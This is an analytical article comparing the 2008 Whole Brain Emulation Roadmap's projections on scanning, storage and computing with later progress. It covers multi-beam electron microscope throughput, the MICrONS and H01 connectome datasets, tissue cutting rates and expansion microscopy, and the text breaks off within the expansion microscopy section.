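# How the 2008 Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap's Projections Compare with Later Progress

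## What the 2008 roadmap claimed and how its claims can be scored

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a particular brain into software. Technicians would preserve the brain, scan its structure in very fine detail, turn the scan into a computer model of its cells and their connections, and run that model. If the copy were faithful enough, it would behave as the original brain would have. Nobody has done this with a human brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, usually called the roadmap, University of Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) estimated how much scanning, storage and computing the job needed, and asked how soon technical progress might supply each. Many of their estimates included a date or a speed, and enough time has passed to compare them with what happened.

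### Where the roadmap came from

Sandberg and Bostrom worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which held a workshop on whole brain emulation on 26 and 27 May 2007. They list thirteen participants, some of whom built instruments. Kenneth Hayworth was developing a machine that cuts brain tissue into ultrathin slices, and Bruce McCormick had worked on a microscope that slices and images at once. McCormick died later that year, and Sandberg and Bostrom dedicated the report to his memory. Other participants worked in more distant fields, including the economist Robin Hanson and the nanotechnology theorists Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas. The group considered only feasibility, leaving aside ethics, personal identity and social consequences. Hayworth also supplied text for the report's chapter on scanning, which covers the machine he was building.

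The roadmap combines a paper that the participants had read beforehand with their later suggestions. Sandberg and Bostrom called it "only … a first draft" and expected others to correct it. They also adopted what the computer scientist Nick Szabo called "falsifiable design", in which designers of untested technology list their untested assumptions along with experiments that could check them. Scoring the roadmap is therefore roughly what Sandberg and Bostrom asked for, though they had laboratory experiments in mind more than a review eighteen years later.

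### What would count as an emulation

Brains work largely through neurons, cells that send brief electrical pulses called spikes along thin fibres. At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, a spike usually releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom rounded this up to 10<sup>11</sup> and assumed 10<sup>15</sup> connections between them. A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them. In 2008 biologists had one for *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons.

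A connectome is not yet a working model, and not every working model is an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom separated emulation from simulation with a short piece of mathematics. Take a system whose state x changes from moment to moment by a rule f, given inputs I, and whose outputs O depend on the state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

One system simulates another if, given a matching starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It *emulates* the other system only if it also follows the same internal rule, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

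*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the gap with a language model trained on a person's diary. Such a model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions. But a diary contains far too little information to determine the structure of the writer's brain, so if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably invent one. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

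The strict definition is hard to meet because brains are probably chaotic, so a tiny error in the starting state would grow until the copy and the original diverged. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore required only that the errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might have done.

Sandberg and Bostrom also assumed that people could build an emulation without a theory of thought, using only a complete list of the brain's parts and rules for how each part affects its neighbours. This depends on what they called scale separation, meaning that events below some level of detail don't matter individually. Computers have this property, so a programmer can ignore the exact currents in a chip and work with ones and zeros. Sandberg and Bostrom said that emulation would be infeasible if brains lacked this property at every usable scale.

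### The level of detail

The difficulty of everything else depends on where that cut-off lies. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted an eleven-level scale that the neuroscientist John Fiala had introduced at the workshop.

| Level | Name | What the model contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions as modules, and the links between them |
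| 3 | Analog network population model | Groups of neurons, with their activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Neurons, their spikes and the changing state of their synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Level 4 plus ion channels, currents and voltages in many compartments of each neuron |
| 6 | Metabolome | Level 5 plus concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Level 6 plus protein concentrations and gene expression |
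| 8 | States of protein complexes | Level 7 plus the way proteins have joined together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Level 8 plus their location and the cell's internal geometry |
| 10 | Single molecules | Level 9 plus the position of every molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Emulations further down the table need more computing power, but a modeller who works further up and leaves out the chemistry has to understand what the chemistry was doing.

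In an informal poll, workshop participants generally chose levels 4 to 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 or 9. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual brain, and that level 6 or deeper was probably necessary to capture everything that ion channels and proteins contribute. For levels 4 to 6, the group agreed on a scan with voxels (three-dimensional picture elements) of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less and an image must resolve much smaller distances to follow them.

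This was a show of hands in a small group, but the scoring depends heavily on which level is chosen. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that level 6 needs ten million times the processing power of level 4. A hardware projection can therefore look excellent at one level and hopeless at another, so a score means little without the level it applies to.

Emulating a brain at the chosen level requires three capabilities. *Scanning* means preserving, cutting and imaging the brain. *Translation* turns the images into a model, using software that traces the cells, finds the synapses, identifies cell types and estimates how strongly each part acts on the others. *Simulation* means running the model with enough memory and processing power, and with some sort of body and surroundings for the emulated brain to interact with. Sandberg and Bostrom expected these capabilities to advance at different speeds because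 their funding came from different sources. A mass market funded better computers and research grants funded better microscopes, but almost nobody was paying for the automatic identification of synapses or for handling a whole brain's worth of slices. Sandberg and Bostrom considered such neglected tasks the hardest to forecast.

### Four kinds of claim

The roadmap's projections do not all promise the same thing, and lumping them together produces unfair verdicts in both directions.

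Some of the roadmap's claims extrapolate hardware trends to specific years. A level 4 emulation needs 8,000 terabytes of memory (10<sup>15</sup> connections at eight bytes each), and Sandberg and Bostrom projected that a million dollars would buy that much in 2019. This is a capacity date, the year in which hardware of a stated power becomes affordable, not a prediction that anyone will have an emulation to run on it. Readers have confused the two. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for example, credits Sandberg and Bostrom with a probability of about 50 percent that whole brain emulation arrives by 2064, but no such probability appears in their section on forecasting or in their closing discussion. There they estimated when the resources for an emulation would first exist at a given price, including a rough conclusion that human emulation "should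 be possible" before mid-century if level 5 models suffice.

A capacity date can be scored by its factor error, which is the ratio between the projected quantity and the achieved one, or by how many years early or late the target was reached. If a million dollars had bought only 800 terabytes in 2019 (an invented figure), the projection would have been too optimistic by a factor of ten.

The decade time, Sandberg and Bostrom's term for the years a technology takes to improve tenfold, links the two. With a decade time of D years, a quantity grows by a factor of 10<sup>t/D</sup> in t years, and making up a shortfall of a factor F takes D × log<sub>10</sub>F years. They put the decade time of memory per dollar at 4.8 years. A thousandfold gain is three tenfold gains and takes 3 × 4.8 = 14.4 years, so they subtracted 14.4 years from their memory dates for a project with a billion dollars to spend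 instead of a million.

By the same arithmetic, if the brain turned out to need ten times more memory than estimated, the date would slip by only about five years, provided the trend held steady. A slowdown in the trend would matter much more. The 2019 target lay eleven years ahead, or about 2.3 tenfold gains. Had the decade time stretched to ten years right after publication, the wait would have been about 23 years and the date 2031. Lateness should be calculated from the actual price record, because converting a factor error into years with the 2008 decade time will understate the delay if progress has slowed.

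Other claims concern a machine that engineers had not yet built. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a scanning electron microscope with 1,000 beams, each recording a million voxels per second, "appears reachable within the next ten years". The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies announced the roadmap on 29 October 2008, in *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap Now Available from FHI*, so the ten years ended in autumn 2018. The beams' combined speed, a billion voxels per second, is what matters for scanning a brain. A microscope could therefore meet the target with fewer, faster beams but would miss it with 1,000 slower ones.

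A similar exercise gives some support for scoring the capability rather than the design. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) checked the expectations in a 2014 collection of essays by leading neuroscientists. Mineault found that tool-building neuroscience had often delivered a capability that someone had called for, even where the proposed method failed. Mineault also concluded that people are very bad at predicting exponential technology, which is a reason for caution, especially about the roadmap's hardware claims that give dates.

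Sandberg and Bostrom also calculated how long 1,000 of these microscopes would take to image a human brain, a project that nobody had funded. At the chosen voxel size, a brain contains about 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> voxels. They assumed that only a tenth of it would need imaging at full resolution, leaving 1.1 × 10<sup>20</sup>. At a billion voxels per second each, the microscopes would together record 10<sup>12</sup> voxels per second and finish in 1.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or about three and a half years, which they reported as "less than 4 years". The arithmetic is correct, and the estimate can be scored by replacing its inputs with the values that engineers have since achieved. If each microscope ran at a tenth of the projected speed, the same fleet would need 35 years. It would also need 35 years if the whole brain had to be imaged at full resolution, and the assumption about the full-resolution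 share is much easier to overlook than the one about speed.

The last claims are judgements of difficulty, which have no dates. Sandberg and Bostrom called estimating a model's parameters from images, such as the strength of a synapse from its appearance, the "hardest and currently least understood issue" in interpreting scans. We can't calculate a factor error for such a claim, but we can ask whether the problem proved harder than related ones. The evidence for this is mostly expert opinion. Zanichelli and colleagues still list inferring function from structure as unsolved, which counts in the roadmap's favour. However, Sandberg and Bostrom also named raw computing power and money for scanning facilities as the factors most likely to hold back large simulations. On hardware, Zanichelli and colleagues now point to memory capacity and the speed of connections between processors instead.

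The roadmap's claims can be compared with the rival judgements of early critics. Clow (2010), in *Doug Clow on the Whole Brain Emulation roadmap*, found the work serious and reasonably well informed but stressed, as Sandberg and Bostrom had, how speculative it was. David Matthewman was harsher in comments that a blogger republished as *David Matthewman on the Whole Brain Emulation roadmap*. He objected that the plan offered no way to read the state of the neurons, and called scanning speed a showstopper for methods that resolve about five nanometres. The objection about neuron state is close to the difficulty that Sandberg and Bostrom had ranked as hardest. His view of scanning speed contradicts theirs, and that disagreement can be settled with microscope records.

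### Can a conditional forecast fail?

One objection to scoring the conditional claims is that a forecast can't be proved wrong if its condition is never met. "Less than 4 years" described what would happen if somebody bought the thousand microscopes. Nobody did, so no event since 2008 can have made it false. The hardware dates are also conditional, because Sandberg and Bostrom calculated them "assuming that Moore's law continues unchanged". Moore's law here means the long-running exponential growth in what a computer chip can do.

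The objection is right about the totals but weaker against the premises, because people have since measured the number of beams, the speed of each beam, the rate of slicing and the price of memory separately, whether or not they were trying to emulate a brain. Moore's law is also a premise that can be checked. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it would probably continue for some time, so if it slowed early, they were wrong on that point. They never predicted that a sponsor would pay for a human brain scan, so the lack of a sponsor doesn't count against them.

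A premise is harder to score if it failed because nobody funded the work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. In a field that small, a machine may be missing because it is hard to build or because it had no customers, and it is not always possible to tell which from the record. The roadmap's own reasoning sometimes helps. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the 1,000-beam microscope to follow from the chip industry's work on drawing circuits with many electron beams at once, not from funding by brain scientists, so a shortage of money for emulation is a poor excuse if that microscope came late.

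The total would be unproven even if every premise were correct. A thousand slicing machines running for years would lose and tear some sections, and measurements on a single machine do not establish how much of a whole brain would be lost or damaged.

### The 2025 reassessment

Sandberg and Bostrom's first draft went a long time without a revision. In 2019 the Carboncopies Foundation, a group that promotes research on brain emulation, reunited some of the 2007 participants for an online workshop. The foundation's *Oxford Roadmap Review* describes the workshop as the start of an update planned with the Future of Humanity Institute.

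The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli and colleagues, is the fullest later reassessment. Maximilian Schons recounts on the project's page that it began in November 2024, when he and Isaak Freeman set out to write an article and found that they had no basis for half of what they wanted to claim. The preprint came out in October 2025 and the final version in January 2026. The report has 175 pages, covers the worm, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human, and comes with 24 public datasets.

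Zanichelli and colleagues kept the 2008 distinction between emulation and simulation but changed the list of capabilities to recording the activity of living brains, mapping brain structure, and modelling. The 2008 plan relied on a scan of dead tissue for nearly everything the model needed. Zanichelli and colleagues added recording, partly to set the model's parameters and partly to check its behaviour, because they do not think anyone can yet infer a neuron's function from its shape.

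Sandberg called the report "the most useful quantitative update I've seen on the whole brain emulation roadmap". His opinion carries some weight because he is the roadmap's first author, but he is also a listed contributor to the project, and the quotation appears on the project's own page. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* offers a more independent opinion. It relies mainly on the report and calls it "by far the best source" for detailed reading.

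Its numbers still need some care. The storage estimate for a human brain scan at 10 nanometres fell from 2–2.8 zettabytes in the preprint to 1–1.4 in the final version, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. The lower range corresponds to one byte per voxel. The threshold for calling a recording or model "whole brain" also rose, from 90 to 95 percent of neurons. The team disclosed that it used language models to extract data from papers and draft some sections, which its members then checked. The chapters are organised by organism and method rather than by the 2008 claims, so a reader who wants to know how a particular projection fared has to find the matching figure and calculate the ratio.

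## How fast electron microscopes scan brain tissue

Scanning a brain as the roadmap proposed requires cutting it into very thin sections and imaging them with microscopes. Imaging has become much faster since 2008. Cutting has hardly sped up, although cutting speed has mattered less so far.

### Cutting and imaging thin sections

Electron microscopes can resolve details of a few nanometres, enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres and see individual synapses. They show only a thin layer of tissue at a time, so a three-dimensional scan needs a long series of layers. Technicians preserve the tissue, stain it with heavy metals that make cell membranes stand out, and set it in hard resin. They then use a diamond knife to cut it into sections 30 to 50 nanometres thick. Each section gives one image, and software stacks the images into a volume. Each pixel is also a voxel of that volume, with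 a depth equal to the section's thickness.

A scanning electron microscope sweeps a focused beam across the tissue and records one pixel at a time. A transmission electron microscope sends a broad beam through the section onto a camera that records millions of pixels at once, which can make it faster. But in 2008 technicians had to scoop each floating section off a water surface with an eyelash and lay it on a tiny metal grid, and Sandberg and Bostrom ruled this out for large volumes.

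Some machines avoided the problem by cutting the tissue inside the microscope. They imaged the top of the block, destroyed that layer with a knife or a beam of ions, and imaged the next. Nothing got lost in handling, but no layer could be imaged again once it was destroyed. Sandberg and Bostrom preferred ATLUM, the Harvard prototype that Hayworth was developing, which caught each section on a moving tape as it came off the knife. The sections survived, so researchers could stain them more heavily and image them repeatedly.

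### The 2008 arithmetic

Sandberg and Bostrom first calculated scanning times for a block of 10 cubic millimetres, which contains 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> voxels of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres each. Machines that cut the tissue inside the microscope recorded about 100,000 voxels per second (100 kHz), partly because an uncut block takes only a light stain. At that speed, scanning the block would take about 2,500 years, which the roadmap rounds to "on the order of 2,000". Sections collected on tape could be imaged at a million voxels per second (1 MHz), which would still take about 250 years.

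The roadmap estimated that imaging a human brain, with only a tenth of it at full resolution, would take less than four years. This estimate used 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> voxels, which corresponds to a realistic brain volume of 1,375 cubic centimetres. Elsewhere the roadmap gives 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> voxels, which would raise the imaging time to 4.4 years but implies a volume of 1,750 cubic centimetres, too large for most people.

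Sandberg and Bostrom based their cutting estimate on the ATLUM prototype, which had cut a tenth of a cubic millimetre into 400 sections at about four minutes per section. If it sustained that rate, it would finish the 10 cubic millimetre block in three months, but a human brain would take roughly 34,000 years. They therefore assumed 1,000 machines, each ten times faster than the prototype, which would cut a human brain in 3.5 years. They called this "an enormous feat" and gave no date for the tenfold increase in speed.

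### The thousand-beam microscope

The microscope did have a date: Sandberg and Bostrom thought 1,000 beams at 1 MHz each reachable by autumn 2018.

Using multiple beams gets around a physical limit on how fast a single beam can scan. If a beam moves on too quickly, the microscope collects too few electrons from each spot, and the image becomes noisy. A stronger beam reduces the noise, but as *How innovations in methodology offer new prospects for volume electron microscopy* explains, the electrons packed into it repel each other and blur the image. A multi-beam microscope splits one electron source into many weaker beams that scan separate small patches at the same time.

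The German optics company ZEISS announced the first such machine for brain research, the MultiSEM 505, in November 2014. *ZEISS Presents World's Fastest Scanning Electron Microscope* (Thomas, 2014) reports that it had 61 beams and a top speed of 1.22 billion pixels per second. That is 20 MHz per beam. A year later, *ZEISS Increases the Speed of the World's Fastest Scanning Electron Microscope* (Manton-O'Byrne, 2015) reported a version with 91 beams. The current model, the MultiSEM 706, also has 91 beams, but ZEISS lists a top speed of 80 MHz for each.

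| Machine | Beams | Top speed per beam (MHz) | Peak total (gigapixels per second) | Maker's sustained rate (gigapixels per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap projection for 2018 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 (assumed) |
| MultiSEM 505 (2014) | 61 | 20 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| MultiSEM 506 (2015) | 91 | 20 | 1.8 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| MultiSEM 706 (current) | 91 | 80 | 7.3 | 0.8 |

The sustained rates in the table are calculated from hourly figures, assuming one byte per pixel where the source gives bytes. ZEISS said the 505 produces up to 1 terabyte per hour and the 506 up to 1.5, but Manton-O'Byrne reported more than 2 trillion pixels per hour for the 506. The 706 produces more than 3 terabytes per hour.

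The projection of 1,000 beams was too optimistic by a factor of 11. ZEISS stopped far short of that number, as did the Dutch company Delmic, whose FAST-EM has 64 beams according to *Morphomics via next-generation electron microscopy*. Engineers exceeded the projected peak speed about four years early, using fewer but faster beams.

Sandberg and Bostrom were also right to expect a link with the chip industry, since ZEISS sells the 91-beam microscope to both chip makers and brain researchers.

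### Peak speed and sustained speed

The human brain estimate assumes that every machine sustains a billion voxels per second for three and a half years. Real microscopes stop to move the sample, wait for it to settle, refocus and undergo repairs, so their peak speed is the wrong measure for judging the estimate.

Multi-beam microscopes also run more slowly on brain tissue than advertised. *Fast imaging of millimeter-scale areas with beam deflection transmission electron microscopy* (Zheng, Own and colleagues, 2024) cites a large dataset from a 61-beam microscope that spent 200 nanoseconds on each pixel, or 5 MHz per beam. After overheads, the effective rate was 0.19 gigapixels per second. *A Convenient All-Cell Optical Imaging Method Compatible with Serial SEM* reports that another laboratory ran its 61-beam ZEISS at only 1.25 MHz per beam, close to the speed that Sandberg and Bostrom had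 assumed. At that speed, before overheads, 61 beams record 0.08 gigapixels per second and a thousand would record 1.25.

Faster beams can make up for having fewer of them when the sample gives a strong signal, but laboratories have often had to slow down on stained brain tissue, so the shortfall in beams does matter. Measured against 0.19 gigapixels per second, the projection was about five times too optimistic. ZEISS's sustained rate for the 706 is within 20 percent of the projection, but that is a manufacturer's figure, not a record from a long run on brain tissue.

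The Roadmap's projection was five times too optimistic, which is still a good result for a machine that nobody had built. The 61-beam microscope was 190 times faster than the single-beam microscope of 2008. At the same voxel size, it would scan the 10 cubic millimetre block in about 16 months instead of 250 years.

Transmission microscopes have become serious competitors. Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that using fragile sections on grids could ever scale up, but added in parentheses that someone might modify a machine like ATLUM to collect sections on tape with ready-made slots. Engineers did almost exactly that with GridTape, which has a row of holes, each covered with a film thin enough for electrons to pass through.

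Yin, Brittain and colleagues at the Allen Institute in Seattle ran GridTape through old transmission electron microscopes they had fitted with fast cameras (*A petascale automated imaging pipeline for mapping neuronal circuits*, 2020). They bought 1980s instruments for about $125,000 each and spent roughly as much again on components. An upgraded microscope recorded 0.5 gigapixels per second in bursts, but 0.1 with overheads included. Much of the difference came from moving the stage. The camera's field of view was only about 20 micrometres wide, so covering a square millimetre took thousands of moves.

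Zheng and colleagues reduced that delay by bending the electron beam to photograph nine neighbouring patches before the stage moves, which raised the net rate to 0.3 gigapixels per second. They estimated that four such microscopes running without interruption could image a cubic millimetre in five weeks, but in practice one or two were usually offline for repairs or testing.

### Two samples of about a cubic millimetre

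Yin and colleagues built their system for MICrONS, a project to map a piece of mouse visual cortex whose activity other members of the team had recorded in the living animal. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) reports that the block measured 1.3 × 0.87 × 0.82 millimetres. An automated knife cut 27,972 sections, each 40 nanometres thick, onto GridTape in 12 days, while people worked shifts around the clock, ready to stop it if several sections in a row were at risk. Five transmission microscopes then took about six months to image 26,652 of the sections at 4 nanometres per pixel, producing 2 petabytes of raw data.

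Two petabytes over six months averages about 0.026 gigapixels per second per microscope, one-twentieth of the better cameras' burst rate. Yin and colleagues recorded the causes of most of the gap. They started with slower cameras and upgraded only three microscopes, partway through. The microscopes were up about 65 percent of the time, and the team had to image about a tenth of the sections again.

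The other sample, H01, is human. Surgeons removed it from the temporal lobe of a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team collected 5,019 sections on tape, with an average thickness of 33.9 nanometres. The team then mounted the sections on silicon wafers, according to Google's *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* (2021), and imaged them with a 61-beam ZEISS electron microscope at 4 nanometres per pixel. The dataset occupies 1.4 petabytes and covers 1.05 cubic millimetres. The sample is a slab about 3 millimetres long and only 0.17 millimetres thick, because the team wanted all six layers of the cortex and could not image fast enough to use a thicker piece.

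The imaging took "a full year", according to Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created*, which works out to an average of 0.04 gigapixels per second. Zheng and colleagues cite 0.19 gigapixels per second, probably for the same dataset, and at that speed the imaging would take about 12 weeks. If the magazine's figure is accurate, the microscope was producing usable images for less than a quarter of the year. The roadmap's microscope would have imaged the same volume in about ten days.

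Laboratories had expected to go faster. *Imaging a 1 mm3 Volume of Rat Cortex Using a MultiBeam SEM* (2016) estimated that imaging a cubic millimetre would take six years with the fastest single beam, and promised to do it in under six months with a multi-beam machine. That project's microscope was already running at 0.2 gigapixels per second. Eight years later, Zheng and colleagues' net rate was 0.3 gigapixels per second, so most of the gain in practical speed came before 2016.

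The cutting estimate can also be checked against MICrONS, which cut roughly 0.1 cubic millimetres per day, the same as the 2008 prototype. It cut a section every 37 seconds instead of every four minutes, but the sections were five or six times smaller. Yin and colleagues say that a cubic millimetre usually takes about a week, which is only slightly faster. Sandberg and Bostrom were therefore right that a machine could sustain the prototype's pace, and cutting 10 cubic millimetres in about three months now looks realistic. The tenfold speedup they needed for a human brain has not appeared in these projects. There was little reason to pursue it when a block could take 12 days to cut and six months to image.

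Damage was manageable at this scale, but it led Bae and colleagues to process only an 800-micrometre stretch in which no two consecutive sections were missing and overall loss was about 0.1 percent. Within that stretch, they still had to change the knife and trim the block again, which split the data into two parts that software had to reconstruct separately. A human brain is more than a million times larger than this sample, so the many machines needed to cut it would face such interruptions constantly.

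### The ten-cubic-millimetre experiment

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed using their 10 cubic millimetre block to study why some cells in the primary visual cortex respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle. Researchers had known about this response for decades but still disagreed about the wiring responsible. The study would trace parts of more than a hundred neurons and thousands of synapses in a cat or a primate, including the incoming fibres from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. A model of that wiring should then reproduce how a few of the cells respond. Sandberg and Bostrom called this "potentially feasible in the near-term".

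The estimate depended on imaging only about a thousandth of the block at full resolution. A researcher would scan the whole block at low resolution in a few days, pick a neuron, and then rescan only the places where its branches ran. Imaging a thousandth of 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> voxels at 1 MHz takes about three months, so the main part of the estimate is sound.

The coarse scan is more doubtful. The block's 50-nanometre sections have a total area of 0.2 square metres. In three days, a 1 MHz microscope could cover that area only with pixels almost a micrometre wide, which would show cell bodies but not thin fibres. Scanning every section at 50 nanometres per pixel would have taken it two and a half years. A microscope running at 0.19 gigapixels per second could do it in about five days, so faster machines have since made the original plan much more practical.

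Ten years would be a generous reading of "near-term". In 2018 the Allen Institute's microscopes were imaging a single cubic millimetre. That December, *Multi-Beam Scanning Electron Microscopy for High-Throughput Imaging in Connectomics Research*, by two ZEISS employees (Eberle and Zeidler, 2018), described mapping volumes of that size as "now within reach". Ten cubic millimetres was still some way off. MICrONS came closest to the proposal's aim because it combined wiring and activity in visual cortex, but it used a mouse, covered about a tenth of the proposed volume and did not trace fibres back to the thalamus.

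A project of the full size is now under way, though in a different part of the brain. The United States National Institutes of Health (NIH) is paying a Harvard-led team to image 10 cubic millimetres of the mouse hippocampal formation, a region important for memory and navigation. According to NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* grant record, Jeff Lichtman leads the project and the grant runs from September 2023 to August 2028, so even if the work finishes on time, it will be twenty years after the roadmap. Google, a partner, describes it as one of 11 projects in a $150 million programme.

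In late 2026 the project had almost two years of its grant left. Its target is about 2 percent of a mouse brain. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2025) reports that electron microscopy had so far succeeded on volumes of up to about a cubic millimetre. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director* says the wider programme will take many years.

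The Harvard team also plans to change the cutting method. According to the NIH abstract, it will cut thicker sections, image the surface of each with a multi-beam microscope, strip off a thin layer with an ion beam, and repeat until the section is gone. This combines two approaches that Sandberg and Bostrom had treated as alternatives. It needs far fewer knife cuts, which should ease the cutting problem, but it destroys the tissue, so nobody can return to a section later to follow an interesting fibre.

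### A connectome "in the very near future"

Sandberg and Bostrom end the roadmap's chapter on scanning by saying that ATLUM or the knife-edge scanning microscope should very soon allow researchers to build "a detailed connectome of the brain," including the precise wiring of cortical minicolumns. A minicolumn is a narrow vertical group of neurons running through the layers of the cortex.

McCormick's knife-edge microscope was fast enough to scan a mouse brain in a hundred hours, but it did not meet the roadmap's standard for resolution. It uses light, and its best resolution was 0.3 micrometres, 60 times coarser than the 5 nanometres that Sandberg and Bostrom required, so its images would not have shown the synapses.

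ATLUM had the necessary resolution but was too slow. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres by NIH's figures, and the prototype would have needed more than a decade to cut one. Imaging it with a 1 MHz microscope would then have taken over 12,000 years. If "the brain" meant a mammal's, the claim was badly wrong under any reading of "very near".

Researchers did image smaller brains and smaller pieces of cortex with electron microscopes, but later than the roadmap's wording suggests. Zanichelli and colleagues list several complete adult fruit fly connectomes. They also list larval zebrafish brains that researchers have imaged whole but not finished correcting. For minicolumns, Bae and colleagues cite a companion study that contains a synapse-level wiring diagram of a column of mouse cortex. Their overview appeared in April 2025, more than sixteen years after the roadmap.

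### Imaging only a selected tenth

Researchers do image selectively, but not in the way the human brain estimate requires. *Large Volume Electron Microscopy and Neural Microcircuit Analysis* describes a typical procedure. The team scanned rat cortex at 40 to 50 nanometres per pixel, then chose a square 100 micrometres across and rescanned only that at 4 nanometres per pixel. The square covered roughly half a percent of the coarse image's area. The laboratory that ran its ZEISS at 1.25 MHz per beam also chose its target beforehand, using light-microscope pictures of the same sections.

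In both cases the researchers mapped the fine wiring of only one compact region, but an emulation needs the wiring everywhere. For the human brain, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed to save time by using lower resolution for the interiors of cell bodies and for white matter, the bundles of long fibres that link distant regions. White matter makes up less than half of a human brain, so imaging it more coarsely cannot save close to 90 percent of the time. Most of the remaining saving would have to come from grey matter, which is packed with the thin fibres and synapses that the scan is meant to capture.

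The MICrONS and H01 teams instead imaged their chosen regions at full resolution in every usable section. Convenience is probably part of the reason, since following individual fibres would mean pausing the microscope while a person or program worked out where each fibre went next. Scattered targets also require more stage movements, which already waste much of the microscope's time. Once microscopes were fast enough to image a cubic millimetre completely, other researchers could use the same data for questions that the original team had not considered.

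A thousand microscopes at 0.19 gigapixels per second would need about 18 years to image a tenth of the human brain and more than 180 years to image all of it. At the sustained rate ZEISS advertises for the 706, they would need about 4 and 42 years. These times assume the roadmap's voxel size and would more than double with the smaller voxels that the H01 team used. Cutting the brain at the MICrONS pace would take a thousand machines nearly 40 years.

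David Matthewman's early objection that scanning speed was a showstopper at this resolution was therefore too pessimistic about the machines, but it remains fair for a human brain, which has well over 2,000 times the volume of a mouse brain. Scanning a mouse brain no longer seems far-fetched. The Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that it would take 20 electron microscopes about five years to collect the 500 petabytes of data, a figure Schons discusses in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). Each microscope would have to scan 0.16 gigapixels per second, slightly less than a 61-beam machine has already achieved on brain tissue.

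## Scanning with expanded tissue and with X-rays

Sandberg and Bostrom chose electron microscopy after comparing it with about a dozen other ways of imaging tissue. They wrote that it "appears to be the only scanning method that has the right resolution" to follow connections between neurons. Researchers have since traced densely packed neurons with ordinary light microscopes, and X-ray images have begun to show synapses.

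### The 2008 ranking

Sandberg and Bostrom wanted a resolution of about 5 nanometres in at least two directions. A light microscope can resolve only about 200 nanometres, the diffraction limit, because light spreads out as it passes through a lens and points closer together than that blur into one. They knew of ways around this limit, but patterned illumination could reach 50 nanometres but damaged the sample, while a very fine optical probe might reach 5 but worked slowly and only near the surface. Few stains could mark neurons throughout a large block. They therefore gave light microscopy a supporting role, as a source of practice data for tracing software.

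X-ray microscopy came closer, with a resolution of 30 nanometres in specimens up to 10 micrometres thick. But the X-rays damaged tissue, and three-dimensional imaging at that resolution was only a possibility.

Sandberg and Bostrom saw "great promise" in array tomography, which was then a new method. A technician lays ultrathin sections on a glass slide, adds fluorescent antibodies that stick to particular proteins, photographs the sections, washes the antibodies off and repeats the process with others. The technician then stains the sections with metal and images them in an electron microscope. Together, the images combine fine structure with chemical information, which a brain model may need and electron microscopy mostly doesn't provide. The fine structure still had to come from the electron microscope, because the fluorescent images could not resolve details smaller than 200 nanometres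 across.

### How expansion works

Expansion microscopy, which Fei Chen and colleagues introduced in 2015, enlarges the tissue instead of improving the microscope. In *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) describe LICONN, a version developed by the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Google. They first pumped a preservative through a mouse's blood vessels. It contained acrylamide, a building block of the gel they would add later. The acrylamide attached to proteins throughout the brain. They then cut the brain into slices 50 micrometres thick and used other chemicals to give the proteins more points of attachment. Finally, they soaked each slice in a solution that set into a gel, forming a mesh throughout the tissue that held its proteins.

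Heat and detergent broke the bonds that held the tissue together. When the team put the gel in pure water, it swelled about fourfold in every direction, which moved the proteins apart but roughly preserved their arrangement. A second gel, which does not swell, held the first at its expanded size. A third gel then swelled and brought the total expansion to about sixteenfold. The team added a dye that binds to nearly all kinds of protein and imaged the sample with a spinning-disc confocal microscope, a common instrument that scans many points at once.

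The effective resolution is the microscope's own resolution divided by the expansion factor. This microscope resolves about 280 nanometres sideways and 730 in depth, so sixteenfold expansion gives

280 / 16 ≈ 18 nanometres sideways, and 730 / 16 ≈ 46 nanometres in depth.

Early expansion methods enlarged tissue only about fourfold. With the same microscope, this gives a lateral resolution of 70 nanometres, which is too coarse to separate neighbouring nerve fibres 50 nanometres thick.

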